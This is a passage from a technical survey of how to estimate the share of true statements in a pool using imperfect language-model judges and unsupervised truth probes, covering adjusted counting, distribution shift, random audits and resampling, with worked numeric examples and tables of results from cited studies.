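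Changes are easier to measure than levels. The difference between two windows' estimates is (q₂ − q₁)/(h − f), so a constant error in the false-alarm rate nearly cancels. If that rate is assumed to be 0.10 but is really 0.12, a rise from 5% to 10% appears as a rise from 7.5% to 12.4%. Both levels are about 2.5 percentage points too high, but the estimated increase is 4.9 points, close to the true 5.

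Checking a few fresh labels in each window is safer where people can provide them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) fits a curve that converts an AI judge's scores into expected quality, then tests in each new setting whether the average gap between predicted and actual quality is zero. The curve carried over to most of the alternative versions of a chatbot but overestimated the quality of one designed to be unhelpful by 0.31. GPT-5 supplied the ratings used as actual quality, so the result shows agreement with a stronger model, not with people. The test would normally detect a change in the base rate too, since a score that meant a 0.8 chance of being true in a balanced pool means a 0.17 chance in one that is 5% true.

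### Correcting language-model judges

Developers often have one language model grade another's answers and report the share it marks correct, without adjusting for the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues (2025) simulated a judge that marks 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect answers as correct, over the full range of base rates. Confidence intervals around the raw share almost never contained the true accuracy, except near the base rate where the judge's errors cancel. Intervals around an estimate corrected with 200 labelled answers contained it about 95% of the time. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models tested.

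The most relevant simulation for unknown base rates kept the test pool at 50% correct and varied the labelled set from 25% to 75% correct. The corrected estimate stayed unbiased throughout, because h and f do not depend on the mix of labels. Prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, was biased when the two sets had different shares of correct answers. It subtracts the judge's average overcount in the labelled set from the count in the test pool, but the overcount depends on the share of correct answers. This judge overcounts by 20 points when 25% of the answers are correct, by 10 at 50%, and by 0 at 75%. A test pool at 50% gets a raw count of 60%, so a labelled set at 25% would lower the estimate to 40%, and one at 75% would leave it at 60%.

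*When is a judge worth using at all?* If people can label answers from the pool itself, they could simply count the correct ones in a random sample. Lee and colleagues worked out when the same number of human labels is better spent on calibrating a judge, assuming unlimited free verdicts. For a judge that is equally accurate on both classes, the condition is

π(1 − π)(h − f)² ≥ h(1 − h)

The judge must be correct about 85% of the time in a balanced pool and about 96% of the time at a base rate of 5%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close, and GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. In skewed pools, the correction is therefore mainly useful when the reference labels already exist or when nobody can label the new pool, the situation label-free elicitation is meant for.

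Later work found the correction very imprecise with weak judges. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two chatbots people had preferred. The judges' values of h − f ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. With 41 to 49 labelled comparisons, the corrected 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, with about the right coverage.

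That comparison favours prediction-powered inference because the labelled comparisons were a random sample of the pool. Their base rate was already a fair estimate of the pool's, and the judge only had to refine it. When the two base rates differ, the labelled set's base rate is misleading. Chen and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce the variance by estimating the base rate, h and f together. They choose the three values that make all the labels and verdicts most probable, while keeping h and f within ranges that the labelled data supports. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when done separately for groups of items sorted by the judge's confidence. But the method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled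 data have the same base rate, so the gains do not carry over to a pool with a different one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes reporting h − f, also known as Youden's J, before trusting any corrected figure. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, its h − f was only 0.094. The 95% interval ran from −0.056 to 0.247, so its verdicts may have been worse than chance. The interval for Gemma 3's corrected accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

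The problem was worse when comparing two models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on these questions, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that wrongly excluded zero. The judge graded Qwen's answers much more reliably than Gemma's, so the shared rates were wrong for both. With separate rates for each model, the interval included zero but ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

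The extreme case is a judge that flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an ordering assistant that their own company built for a coffee chain. The assistant's automated quality gate failed none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. If we use the gate's results to estimate the share of conversations with a defect, q is zero, and the formula (0 − f)/(h − f) gives zero or less for any judge better than chance.

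A gate that flags nothing would still be informative if we knew its hit rate, which we can estimate only from labelled examples. If 15% or more of conversations were defective, a gate that catches 20% of defective conversations would flag at least one in 100 with 95% probability, so the absence of flags would suggest a lower defect rate. If the gate catches only 2%, the absence of flags would be compatible with every conversation being defective.

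The coffee chain's gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. The language model behind it noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but these notes had no effect on the gate. Because the notes vary between conversations, a team could measure their hit rate and false-alarm rate on a labelled sample and apply the correction to them instead.

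## When true statements in use do not look like those in the reference set

Adjusted counting measures a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f on one set of statements and applies them to another. If the second set differs in more than its base rate π, both rates may be wrong there, and the corrected estimate can be far from the true value while still looking plausible.

### What has to carry over

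Label shift allows only the base rate to change, which is a strict condition for whole statements. The mix of subjects, lengths, styles and difficulties among true statements must be the same in the reference set and the pool, and so must the mix among false statements. Moreo (2025) notes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that anything a fixed rule computes from a statement then also keeps its distribution within each class. This includes a judge's scores and the verdicts used to calculate h and f.

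The rates h and f can stay the same even when label shift doesn't hold. For example, switching a pool from history to geography violates label shift, but h and f don't change if the judge is equally good at both subjects. Adjusted counting would still work, because it needs only those two rates. Expectation-maximization and the methods that fit score distributions might not, because they need the full distribution of scores within each class to stay the same.

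Even the weaker condition is doubtful for truth. People can label only claims they can check, so reference sets tend to contain easier claims than those met in use. Claims in use may also cover other subjects or be written to persuade. Error rates can differ even between two models answering the same questions, as Fiedler found when one pair of rates was wrong for both Gemma and Qwen.

Selection can raise the false-alarm rate without any change in the judge. Suppose a model makes ten wrong attempts at a problem and submits the one with the highest truth score. If the judge accepts each wrong attempt with probability 0.10, independently of the others, it accepts the submitted one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

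### Easy labels and hard claims

Suppose a judge has h = 0.85 and f = 0.10 on the easy claims in a reference set, but h = 0.70 and f = 0.25 on the hard claims in a new pool, where 90% are true. It calls 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 65.5%, of the pool true. With the rates from the easy claims, the correction returns

(0.655 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 74%

The correction would have returned 90% if it had used the rates for hard claims. The corrected figure of 74% is closer than the raw count, but it implies that 26% of the pool is false when only 10% is.

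Lee and colleagues describe the correction as unbiased under distribution shift. That is right if only the mix of labels changes, as in their simulation, but not necessarily under other shifts, such as a move from easy claims to hard ones.

The size of the error depends on the base rate, π. With these rates the correction returns 0.2 + 0.6π, which is 26% for a pool that is 10% true and the correct 50% for a balanced pool. A team that tried the correction on a balanced pool of hard claims would therefore conclude that it worked perfectly.

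The mistake also makes the judge's individual "false" verdicts seem more reliable than they are. Someone using the old rates and the 74% estimate would calculate that about 68% of those verdicts are right, when only 22% are.

Could one avoid the problem by predicting the judge's accuracy on the new pool instead? Moreo proves that this would be no easier. A perfect method for estimating base rates, for predicting a classifier's accuracy or for calibrating its probabilities on unlabelled data could be turned into a perfect method for the other two. For instance, if q is the share of statements the judge calls true, and a₊ and a₋ are the shares of its "true" and "false" verdicts that are right, then

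π = q × a₊ + (1 − q) × (1 − a₋)

In the example, this is 0.655 × 0.962 + 0.345 × 0.783, or 90%. Anyone who could reliably work out a₊ and a₋ without labels would already know the base rate.

Persuasive false claims can cause larger errors. If h stays at 0.85 but f rises to 0.40, a pool that is 5% true gets a raw count of about 42%, and the corrected estimate is 43%.

### Features that a judge mistakes for truth

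A judge's error rates also change when its verdicts depend on something besides truth. If a share s of true statements has some feature, then

h = s × h₁ + (1 − s) × h₂

where h₁ is the hit rate on true statements with the feature and h₂ is the hit rate on those without it. The same holds for f among false statements. If h₁ and h₂ differ, any change in how common the feature is among true statements changes h.

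In the best-known demonstrations, from 2023, Farquhar and colleagues inserted random words or the opinion of a character named Alice into film-review prompts. The models they used are now several generations old. With the random words, the unsupervised methods' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. CCS results varied across 50 random starting points, and many of its probes identified the inserted word with 100% accuracy. CCS predicted Alice's opinion more consistently.

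In a subtler experiment, the task was to choose which of two topics a short text was about, following some worked examples. Alice answered the examples but gave no opinion on the test text. She answered correctly unless the text was about a company, in which case she answered incorrectly because she disliked capitalism. Half the test texts were about companies. On those, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on the other texts. PCA and k-means were accurate on both kinds of text.

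A probe that fails on topics missing from the reference set can make adjusted counting useless. Suppose a probe is wrong 90% of the time on statements about companies and right 90% of the time on everything else. A reference set without companies gives h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, where h is the share of true statements the probe calls true and f is the share of false statements it calls true. In a pool where half the true statements and half the false ones are about companies, h and f are both 0.5. The probe then calls half the pool true, and the correction returns (0.5 − 0.1)/0.8, or 50%, whatever the base rate is.

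Later work makes these results look less general. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the company result on three other models. They did reproduce the effect of added words, and normalising by cluster partly corrected it. On Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for PCA, compared with 94% for a probe trained with labels.

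Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on a Llama 3.1 model in 2026. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense changed most by less than 2. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

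Endorsements and political slant are much more common in some pools than in others, so error rates measured in one pool may not hold in another. The wording of the prompt also matters. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues got more accurate probes from Chinchilla when they prompted it to interpret each question literally. A judge's h and f therefore depend on the prompt as well as the kind of claim.

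### How the estimators do under other kinds of shift

Under label shift, a judge's error rates stay the same, but a score of 0.8 no longer means that a statement has an 80% chance of being true. Under covariate shift, the score keeps that meaning, but the error rates can change. If the base rate changes, an imperfect judge can't keep both its error rates and its calibration, so a user has to decide which to rely on.

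Suppose a classifier gives every statement a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 and is right 90% of the time on balanced data. In a new pool, it gives 80% of the statements 0.9. From these scores, we would estimate that (0.80 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 87.5%, of the pool is true if the classifier's error rates are unchanged, but 74%, the average probability, if its calibration is unchanged.

González and colleagues measured how accurate an estimator is under a kind of shift it was not designed for. They trained classifiers on 5,000 Amazon reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. The table gives the average errors in percentage points when half the training reviews were positive. In the last three columns, the classifiers were trained only on book reviews and tested only on electronics reviews.

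| Estimator | 25% positive, same products | 50% positive, new products | 25% positive, new products | 75% positive, new products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 7.7 | 7.0 | 19.4 | 6.6 |
| Average of uncorrected probabilities | 10.2 | 5.5 | 21.2 | 10.7 |
| Adjusted count | 1.8 | 9.0 | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| Adjusted average of probabilities | 1.7 | 8.7 | 18.3 | 5.6 |
| Histogram matching | 1.7 | 15.5 | 20.3 | 9.3 |
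| Expectation-maximization | 1.5 | 11.5 | 12.4 | 8.6 |

Expectation-maximization was the most accurate method when only the share of positive reviews changed, but the second least accurate when only the products changed. Averaging the uncorrected probabilities was the least accurate in the first case and the most accurate in the second. When both changed, accuracy depended heavily on whether the share of positive reviews rose or fell. This is probably because classifiers trained on books called too many electronics reviews positive, an error that matters most when few reviews are positive.

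A complete switch of products is an extreme case. When the share of books fell by 50 percentage points instead of 100, and the share of positive reviews fell to 25%, expectation-maximization was off by only 2.3 points. González and colleagues recommend expectation-maximization and the adjusted average when the inputs and the base rate change together, but they found no method robust to every kind of shift.

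Correction can also do harm when a change in one subgroup shifts the base rate. González and colleagues varied the share of positive reviews by adding or removing only positive book reviews. Estimators that correct the count were less accurate than under ordinary label shift, while the plain count and the average of uncorrected probabilities were more accurate.

Correcting a judge's count can make it less accurate when the true statements in use differ from those in the reference set, as an invented example shows. A reference set has 300 false statements and 300 true ones, 200 on a familiar subject and 100 on an obscure one. The judge recognizes 95% of the familiar true statements and 65% of the obscure ones, so its hit rate h is 0.85. Its false-alarm rate f is 0.10. If the pool in use has the same statements except the familiar true ones, 25% of it is true, and the judge calls 95 of its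 400 statements true, or 23.75%. The correction, which still assumes h = 0.85, lowers this to 18.3%. The raw count was nearly right because the judge's extra misses happened to offset its false alarms. González and colleagues call such improvements accidental and give the estimator no credit for them.

Moreo found a similar divide using newer classifiers. In the covariate shift tests, language models trained on reviews from one website classified samples with increasing shares of reviews from another. Averaging the uncorrected probabilities worked best among the standard estimators, and even simply counting positive predictions tended to beat the estimators designed for label shift. The best method overall recalibrated the classifier, giving more weight to labelled examples that resembled the new data, and then averaged its probabilities. But on ten tabular datasets with label shift, the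 same method had the worst average rank of the 13 compared.

All of the review datasets were balanced, so the base rate hardly changed in the covariate-shift tests, which favours estimators that do not correct for it. The results of González and colleagues suggest that averaging would have done much worse if the base rate had changed too.

### Which violations show up without labels

If label shift holds, the pool's scores follow a mixture of the two reference distributions, one for true statements and one for false ones. Verdicts alone can hardly test this assumption, but scores sorted into three or more bands can test it, as in this invented example.

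| Statements | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set, true | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Reference set, false | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Pool A | 25% | 40% | 35% |
| Pool B | 28% | 20% | 52% |

Every mixture of the two reference rows has 20% of its scores in the middle band, so pool A cannot have come from label shift. Pool B exactly matches what label shift would produce at a base rate of 70%. But its real base rate could be 90%, if the three bands now contain 25%, 20% and 55% of true statements and 55%, 20% and 25% of false ones.

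Pool B passes the test because a quarter of its true statements score just like reference falsehoods, and a quarter of its false ones score just like reference truths. In general, if these shares are a and b, the scores still fit a mixture perfectly, and the estimated base rate is

π(1 − a) + (1 − π)b

The verdicts on easy and hard claims follow the same formula, with a and b both equal to 0.2. The method will miss a persuasive falsehood that scores exactly like a true claim, though it may flag one that scores somewhat unusually.

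Histogram matching already computes most of what such a test needs. The version Moreo describes picks the mixture closest to the pool's histogram. A large remaining distance would be a warning, though Moreo uses the method only for estimation. The test can miss changes in small pools. In a pool of 200 statements, a middle band that should hold 20% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so a rise to 24% would usually go unnoticed. The test can also give a warning when adjusted counting is safe, for example if the scores become more extreme but the verdicts stay the same.

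The content of the statements provides another check. If the reference set is balanced, label shift can at most double how common any kind of statement is, because at most it replaces one class entirely with the other. If 5% of the reference claims are about medicine but 30% of the pool's are, label shift alone can't explain the difference. Whether h and f have changed depends on how well the judge handles medicine.

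Researchers can also change a feature of a statement without changing its truth, as Farquhar and colleagues did by inserting words and opinions. If adding an endorsement changes many of a judge's verdicts, the judge's error rates are likely to depend on how common endorsements are. This test requires no labels, but someone has to think of the feature. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such feature, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

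None of these checks can detect a change in what counts as true. González and colleagues simulated such a change by varying how many stars a review needed to count as positive. They used equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one to five stars, so 60% were positive when the threshold was three stars and 40% when it was four. The reviews are the same under both definitions, so an estimator trained with one definition gives the same answer when the user means the other. A reference set that counts "mostly true" claims as true would mislead a user with a stricter standard in the same way.

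### Weaker assumptions

In 2022, Chen, Zaharia and Zou proposed a more flexible assumption called sparse joint shift, which lets the base rate and a few features change together. The remaining features must keep the same distribution among statements with the same truth value and the same values for those few features.

If subject is the only such feature, h and f carry over within each subject, so one can apply adjusted counting to each subject and combine the results. The shift caused by adding or removing positive book reviews is similar. González and colleagues note that it would become ordinary label shift if the estimator treated the hidden subgroups as separate classes. But each further division leaves fewer labels per group, and the group of claims too hard for people to check may have none.

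We can then use a range of error rates instead of a single pair. If h may be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.85 and f anywhere from 0.10 to 0.25, a count of 65.5% is consistent with every base rate from 67.5% to 92.5%. This range includes the correct 90% only because the assumed limits include the judge's real error rates on hard claims.

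## Can prior correction rescue label-free elicitation?

Correcting for the base rate can fix a misplaced cut-off and badly scaled probabilities, but not a bad ranking, because it adds the same amount to every statement's log-odds. For example, raising the assumed base rate from 50% to 90% adds about 2.2 to each, so more statements count as true, but their order and the AUROC stay the same.

| Fault | Does the correct base rate fix it? | What else it takes |
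|---|---|---|
| Cut-off in the wrong place | Yes | Nothing, if one simply calls the right share true |
| Probabilities that assume half the statements are true | Yes | Calibrated scores |
| A prompt that leans towards one answer | Yes | The distance between the two classes' average scores |
| Reversed sign | No | A few labelled examples, or good reason to think the larger cluster is the true one |
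| Wrong direction | No | Different training data or a different objective |
| A model already trained on its own lopsided labels | No | Training again from the original model |

Prior correction can change the ranking of statements only when a pool mixes subjects with different base rates. Each subject then gets its own correction, which can reorder statements from different subjects but not those within the same subject. Suppose one statement scores 0.6 in a subject where 20% of claims are true, and another scores 0.5 in a subject where 95% are. If both scores were calculated for balanced data, the corrected probabilities are 27% and 95%.

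*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* comes closest to testing this split on language models. In that study, seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times each, under three prompts. The share of correct answers was 49% in one set of questions and 24% in the other. A statistical model estimated the base rate and the judge's error rates from the ratings alone, allowing for the fact that a judge's repeated ratings tend to be similar. The results depended mostly on h − f, the judge's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate.

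| h − f | Number of settings | AUROC | Average error in the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.48 | 33.5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.70 | 12.0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.85 | 4.6 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.96 | 2.7 points |

So a good judge's ratings can be used to estimate the base rate fairly well without labels, at least when the base rate is 24% or 49%. The researchers then provided the correct labels for 10% of the answers. In the 35 settings where h exceeded f, the average error in the base rate fell from 12.2 points to 2.7, but AUROC also fell, from 0.81 to 0.75. In the other seven settings, where the judge was no better than chance, the error fell from 27.3 points to 4.0, but AUROC rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. Labels on some answers are little help in classifying the rest if the judge can't distinguish true answers from false ones, and with few labels the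 fit sometimes got the sign wrong. The improvement in the base rate is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the labelled answers to have the same share of true answers as the full set.

### Where the error rates could come from

Adjusted counting requires h and f, which a label-free method doesn't provide. The simplest substitute is to estimate them on an easy task with labels, but such a task is better for choosing a probe's sign. Choosing the sign only requires the probe to rank true statements above false ones on both tasks, while reusing h and f requires them to be nearly equal on both. In the earlier example, using rates from easy claims gave an estimate of 74% when the true base rate was 90%.

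Real judges can change by more than that. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that graded AI agents' attempts at web tasks. The judges recognized 84–88% of the successes among the shortest third of attempts, but only 18–48% among the longest. In the paper's own partly simulated benchmark, correcting four agents' scores with one shared pair of error rates left a bias of up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. When Fiedler simulated a weak judge whose h − f differed by 0.3 between two models, correcting with borrowed rates even made the comparison more biased than leaving it uncorrected.

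Labelling a small random sample of the target claims avoids this problem, because the labels come from the pool itself. The next table shows what labelling 100 claims would achieve in a pool of 10,000, when the judge has a hit rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10.

| With 100 random labels | Base rate 5% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| True statements expected among them | 5 | 50 |
| Standard error of the hit rate | 16 points | 5 points |
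| Standard error of the false-alarm rate | 3 points | 4 points |
| Standard error of the base rate, counting the labels | 2.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Standard error of the base rate, adjusted count | 4.1 points | 4.4 points |
| Standard error of the base rate, labels and verdicts combined | 1.9 points | 3.3 points |

In the 5% pool, using the labels to measure h and f gives a worse estimate than ignoring the judge and counting the true labels. Counting five true labels among 100 gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%. The method in the last row instead uses the labels to estimate the share of true statements among those the judge calls true and among those it calls false, then weights the two shares by how often the judge gives each verdict. This works in both pools, though the judge improves the estimate very little at 5%.

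Audits this small have failed in practice. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the difference between two versions of a prompt using 48 labelled items for each, and got an interval from −0.146 to +0.197. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of its judge's error rates from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

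Ameur and colleagues recommend a random audit as the default. Their estimator predicts each attempt's chance of success from the judge's verdict and other features, then adds the average prediction error on the audited attempts, dividing each error by that attempt's chance of selection. Bad predictions make the result noisier but don't bias it, because the selection is random. In a test with 48 combinations of length, task type and tool use, measuring the judge's error rates within each combination left an average error of 18.8 points with 600 labels and 7.7 with 4,800. Auditing a random 12% of attempts kept the error at about 2 points. But the sample has to be random. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenient sample mislead if the judge errs more often on widely seen posts. Auditors also shouldn't stop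 as soon as the interval looks decisive. When Ameur and colleagues recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every attempt, it contained the right value throughout in only 53.5% of runs.

Auditors make mistakes too, especially on the hard claims that label-free elicitation is meant for. If 5% of claims are true and the auditors mislabel 10% of each class, they will count 14% as true, no matter how many claims they label.

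Replacing the auditors with three judges requires formulas that assume independent errors, but language models share many of theirs. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as the judges became more dependent, while a 10% audit stayed below 1 point. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption, but a panel then gives only a range for the base rate, and calculating that range requires limits on the judges' accuracy validated with outside labels. Agreement among judges is also a poor guide to safety, since they can all miss the same false claim. *JuryProbe* (2026) tries to identify when this is likely and sends those claims to be checked against evidence. A panel is probably most useful for showing how much the estimate changes under different assumptions.

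Comparing pools has a similar weakness. A stronger and a weaker model's answers give two pools with different base rates, but a judge's false-alarm rate may also differ between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. This makes the weaker model's pool seem to contain more true answers than it does, which hides some of the difference in base rates that the method relies on.

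### Resampling by rough labels

Since no correction can improve a ranking, a probe with the wrong direction needs different training. One option is the resampling by rough labels that Canavan and colleagues suggested but did not test. Suppose one takes equal numbers of the statements that a weak classifier labels true and labels false. The base rate of the new pool is the average of the real shares of true statements in the two groups:

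½ × [πh / (πh + (1 − π)f) + π(1 − h) / (π(1 − h) + (1 − π)(1 − f))]

| Rough labeller's h and f | Starting at 90% true | Starting at 99% true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 87% | 99% |
| 0.85 and 0.10 | 79% | 97% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 66% | 92% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 54% | 75% |

With rates of 0.85 and 0.10, 60% of the statements labelled false in the first pool are true, so even a pool made up only of those statements would be mostly true. The improvement is still worth having, because going from 90% to 79% true raises the variance due to truth from 36% to about 65% of its value in a balanced pool.

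Models do sometimes label as badly as the first row assumes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, used a pretrained model to label an unbalanced set of film reviews. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 52.5%, so h − f was only 0.05. Combining its labels with human labels for 10% of the reviews raised that average to 93.9%. Human labels chosen by standard methods did about as well without the pretrained model, so the human labels accounted for nearly all of the gain.

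Resampling can also balance the wrong feature. If the weak classifier follows endorsements instead of truth, sampling equal numbers of its two labels produces a pool in which half the claims are endorsed but 90% are still true. The closest method anyone seems to have tried is bootstrapping with equal numbers of confident labels, which Shrivastava and colleagues tested on data that was already roughly balanced.

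Easy labels can supply the direction instead. But with the larger model, a probe that Canavan and colleagues trained on both easy labels and the skewed command sequences did worse than one trained on the easy labels alone.

### Alternating between the base rate and the probe

Another idea is to estimate the base rate from the current probe's scores, refit the probe using that estimate, and repeat. Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025) tested a similar method in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning*. They first have a language model label each statement in a pool as positive or negative, then use 50 correct labels to estimate the real share of positives in each group. They then train a classifier with a loss that corrects for those shares, use it to relabel the pool, and run this cycle five times.

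The loss relies on a theorem by Lu and colleagues that two unlabelled pools are enough to train a classifier if their base rates are known and different. The weights in the loss have the difference between the two base rates in their denominators, so they become very large when the rates are close. Some terms are also negative, which encourages overfitting, so the researchers add a penalty when parts of the loss fall below zero.

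Accuracy improved over the rounds on most of the six tasks, which included spotting Romanian satire and classifying patents. Using 50 labels eventually worked about as well as using the exact shares. Asking GPT-4o to criticize and revise its own labels made them worse on the patent and protein tasks. The method gained little on one fake-news test where the first labels were about 60% accurate, though it did improve accuracy on a protein test that started at about 55%.

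These experiments don't yet show that prior correction would work for a truth probe. They used labelled examples in the first prompt as well as the 50 labels, and they varied the task rather than the base rate. The theory also assumes that the model's labelling errors are random within each class. The true statements that a model labels false are usually the obscure ones, so the statements it labels true and those it labels false differ in more than their proportions of true statements. The classifier may still correct some of these errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

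Without labels, the loop can settle on a wrong answer. For example, a pool might be 90% true and contain a rival feature that is 0.7 times as strong as truth and favours "Yes" in half the contrast pairs. The rival's variance of 1.96t² exceeds truth's 1.44t², so a PCA probe finds the rival. The probe's scores form two equal clusters, so the estimated base rate is 50%. Centring needs no correction at that base rate, so the next fit gives the same probe. If the loop had started from the truth direction, it would have estimated 90% and been equally stable.

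An outside estimate of the base rate can expose this mistake. If an audit shows that about 90% of the claims are true, a probe whose scores divide the pool into equal halves is probably measuring something other than truth. Searching for a direction that divides the pool 90 to 10 could improve the ranking, because it changes the objective as well as the cut-off. But any other feature shared by 90% of the claims would produce the same split.

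### Replacing one half with an estimate

Methods that force half the answers to be true are the easiest to change, because an estimated share can replace the one half, as in OTTER. Even the uncorrected share of a judge's "True" verdicts helps somewhat. Suppose 90% of statements are true, and a judge labels 85% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones "True". The judge then labels 77.5% of all statements "True". Using 77.5% as the target instead of 50% raises the maximum possible accuracy from 60% to 87.5%.

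*Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (2023) adjusts the weights of the answer words to match a chosen label distribution. With an even target, nearly all sensible prompts gave more than 85% accuracy on film reviews, half of which are positive. The same method could use an estimated target. Shin and colleagues also have a version of OTTER for statements that arrive one at a time. It learns one weight per label to reproduce the batch method's answers, then applies those weights to each new statement. The weights reflect the old batch's base rate, so they need updating when that rate changes.

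A training loss needs a little more care, because the share of true statements varies between small batches. If 90% of a pool is true, the share in random batches of 64 has a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points, and forcing every batch to exactly 90% would teach the model some wrong labels. Akiba and colleagues therefore draw a slightly different target for each batch to imitate random sampling. They tested this only on images. The same change would be simple to make to the confidence loss in weak-to-strong training, but nobody seems to have tried it.

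### Adding the negation of every claim

Adding an "It is not the case that..." version of every claim makes exactly half of the statements true, whatever the original base rate. Centring then removes only the effect of the answer word, provided that effect is the same in both kinds of sentence. But truth is now correlated with the absence of "not". If 90% of the original claims are true, 90% of the negated ones are false, and the correlation is 0.8.

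Suppose that "not" affects the pair difference as strongly as truth does, but in a perpendicular direction. PCA then finds the direction halfway between the two. With t = 1, the original true claims score +2.8 and the original false ones score 0, so a cut-off at zero labels half of the false claims true. If "not" is twice as strong as truth, the false claims score +2.9. The probe still gives each claim and its negation opposite labels, as a good probe should, but it labels nearly all of the false claims true. The ranking of the original claims is less affected. With a noise standard deviation of 1, their AUROC is 0.98 when the two effects are equally strong and 0.87 when "not" is twice as strong.

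Centring the negated sentences separately would remove the effect of "not", but it would also bring back the original problem, because one group is 90% true and the other 10% true. A contrast pair is already a claim and its negation, expressed by "Yes" and "No", so adding "not" moves the difficulty from the answer word to another word.

The evidence that models represent truth and polarity together supports this concern, because a direction fitted to both affirmative and negated sentences may suit neither very well. It doesn't show how large the error would be on a skewed pool. Pairs without a marker word, such as "A is heavier than B" and "B is heavier than A", would be safer, but many claims have no natural opposite of this kind.

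### Which combinations researchers have tested

Researchers have tested several parts of a solution on language models, but apparently not the combinations that matter most here. "None found" in the table means that a limited search up to December 2026 found no such test.

| Combination | Test on language models |
|---|---|
| Base rate estimated from repeated ratings, without labels | Yes, at base rates of 24% and 49% |
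| Estimated shares, refitting and relabelling | Yes, by Asano and colleagues, with 50 labels |
| Easy labels combined with a skewed unlabelled pool | Yes, by Canavan and colleagues, with poor results on commands |
| Equal numbers of rough "True" and "False" labels in a prompt | Yes, by Shrivastava and colleagues, on roughly balanced data |
| Output shares set to an estimate | Yes, by Shin and colleagues, with BERT and a few labels per class |
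| Resampling by rough labels, then fitting a truth probe | None found |
| Estimated base rate used to move the cut-off of a truth probe fitted to a skewed pool | None found |
| Negated claims added to a skewed pool before centring | None found |

Newer estimators don't fill these gaps. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports better estimates than expectation-maximization, but the results are for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are datasets of small images.

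### One pool from start to finish

This example combines the steps in the simplified model of centring, and its results are calculated, not measured. A pool has 1,000 claims, 900 of them true. True and false claims are 4 units apart along the truth direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The pool also contains the rival feature from above, which is 0.7 times as strong as truth and unrelated to it.

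| Step | True claims called false | False claims called true | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fit a PCA probe to the whole pool | 450 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2. Move its cut-off to call 90% true | 90 | 90 | 82% | 0.50 |
| 3. Refit on a resampled pool, cut at zero | 184 | 0 | 82% | 0.998 |
| 4. Move the cut-off, base rate estimated at 90% | 6 | 6 | 99% | 0.998 |
| 4. The same, estimated at 85% | 51 | 1 | 95% | 0.998 |
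| 4. The same, estimated at 95% | 0 | 50 | 95% | 0.998 |

The first probe picks up the rival feature. Using the exact base rate to correct its cut-off raises accuracy by 32 points, but only 10 of the 100 claims it then labels false are actually false, the same number we would expect from picking 100 claims at random.

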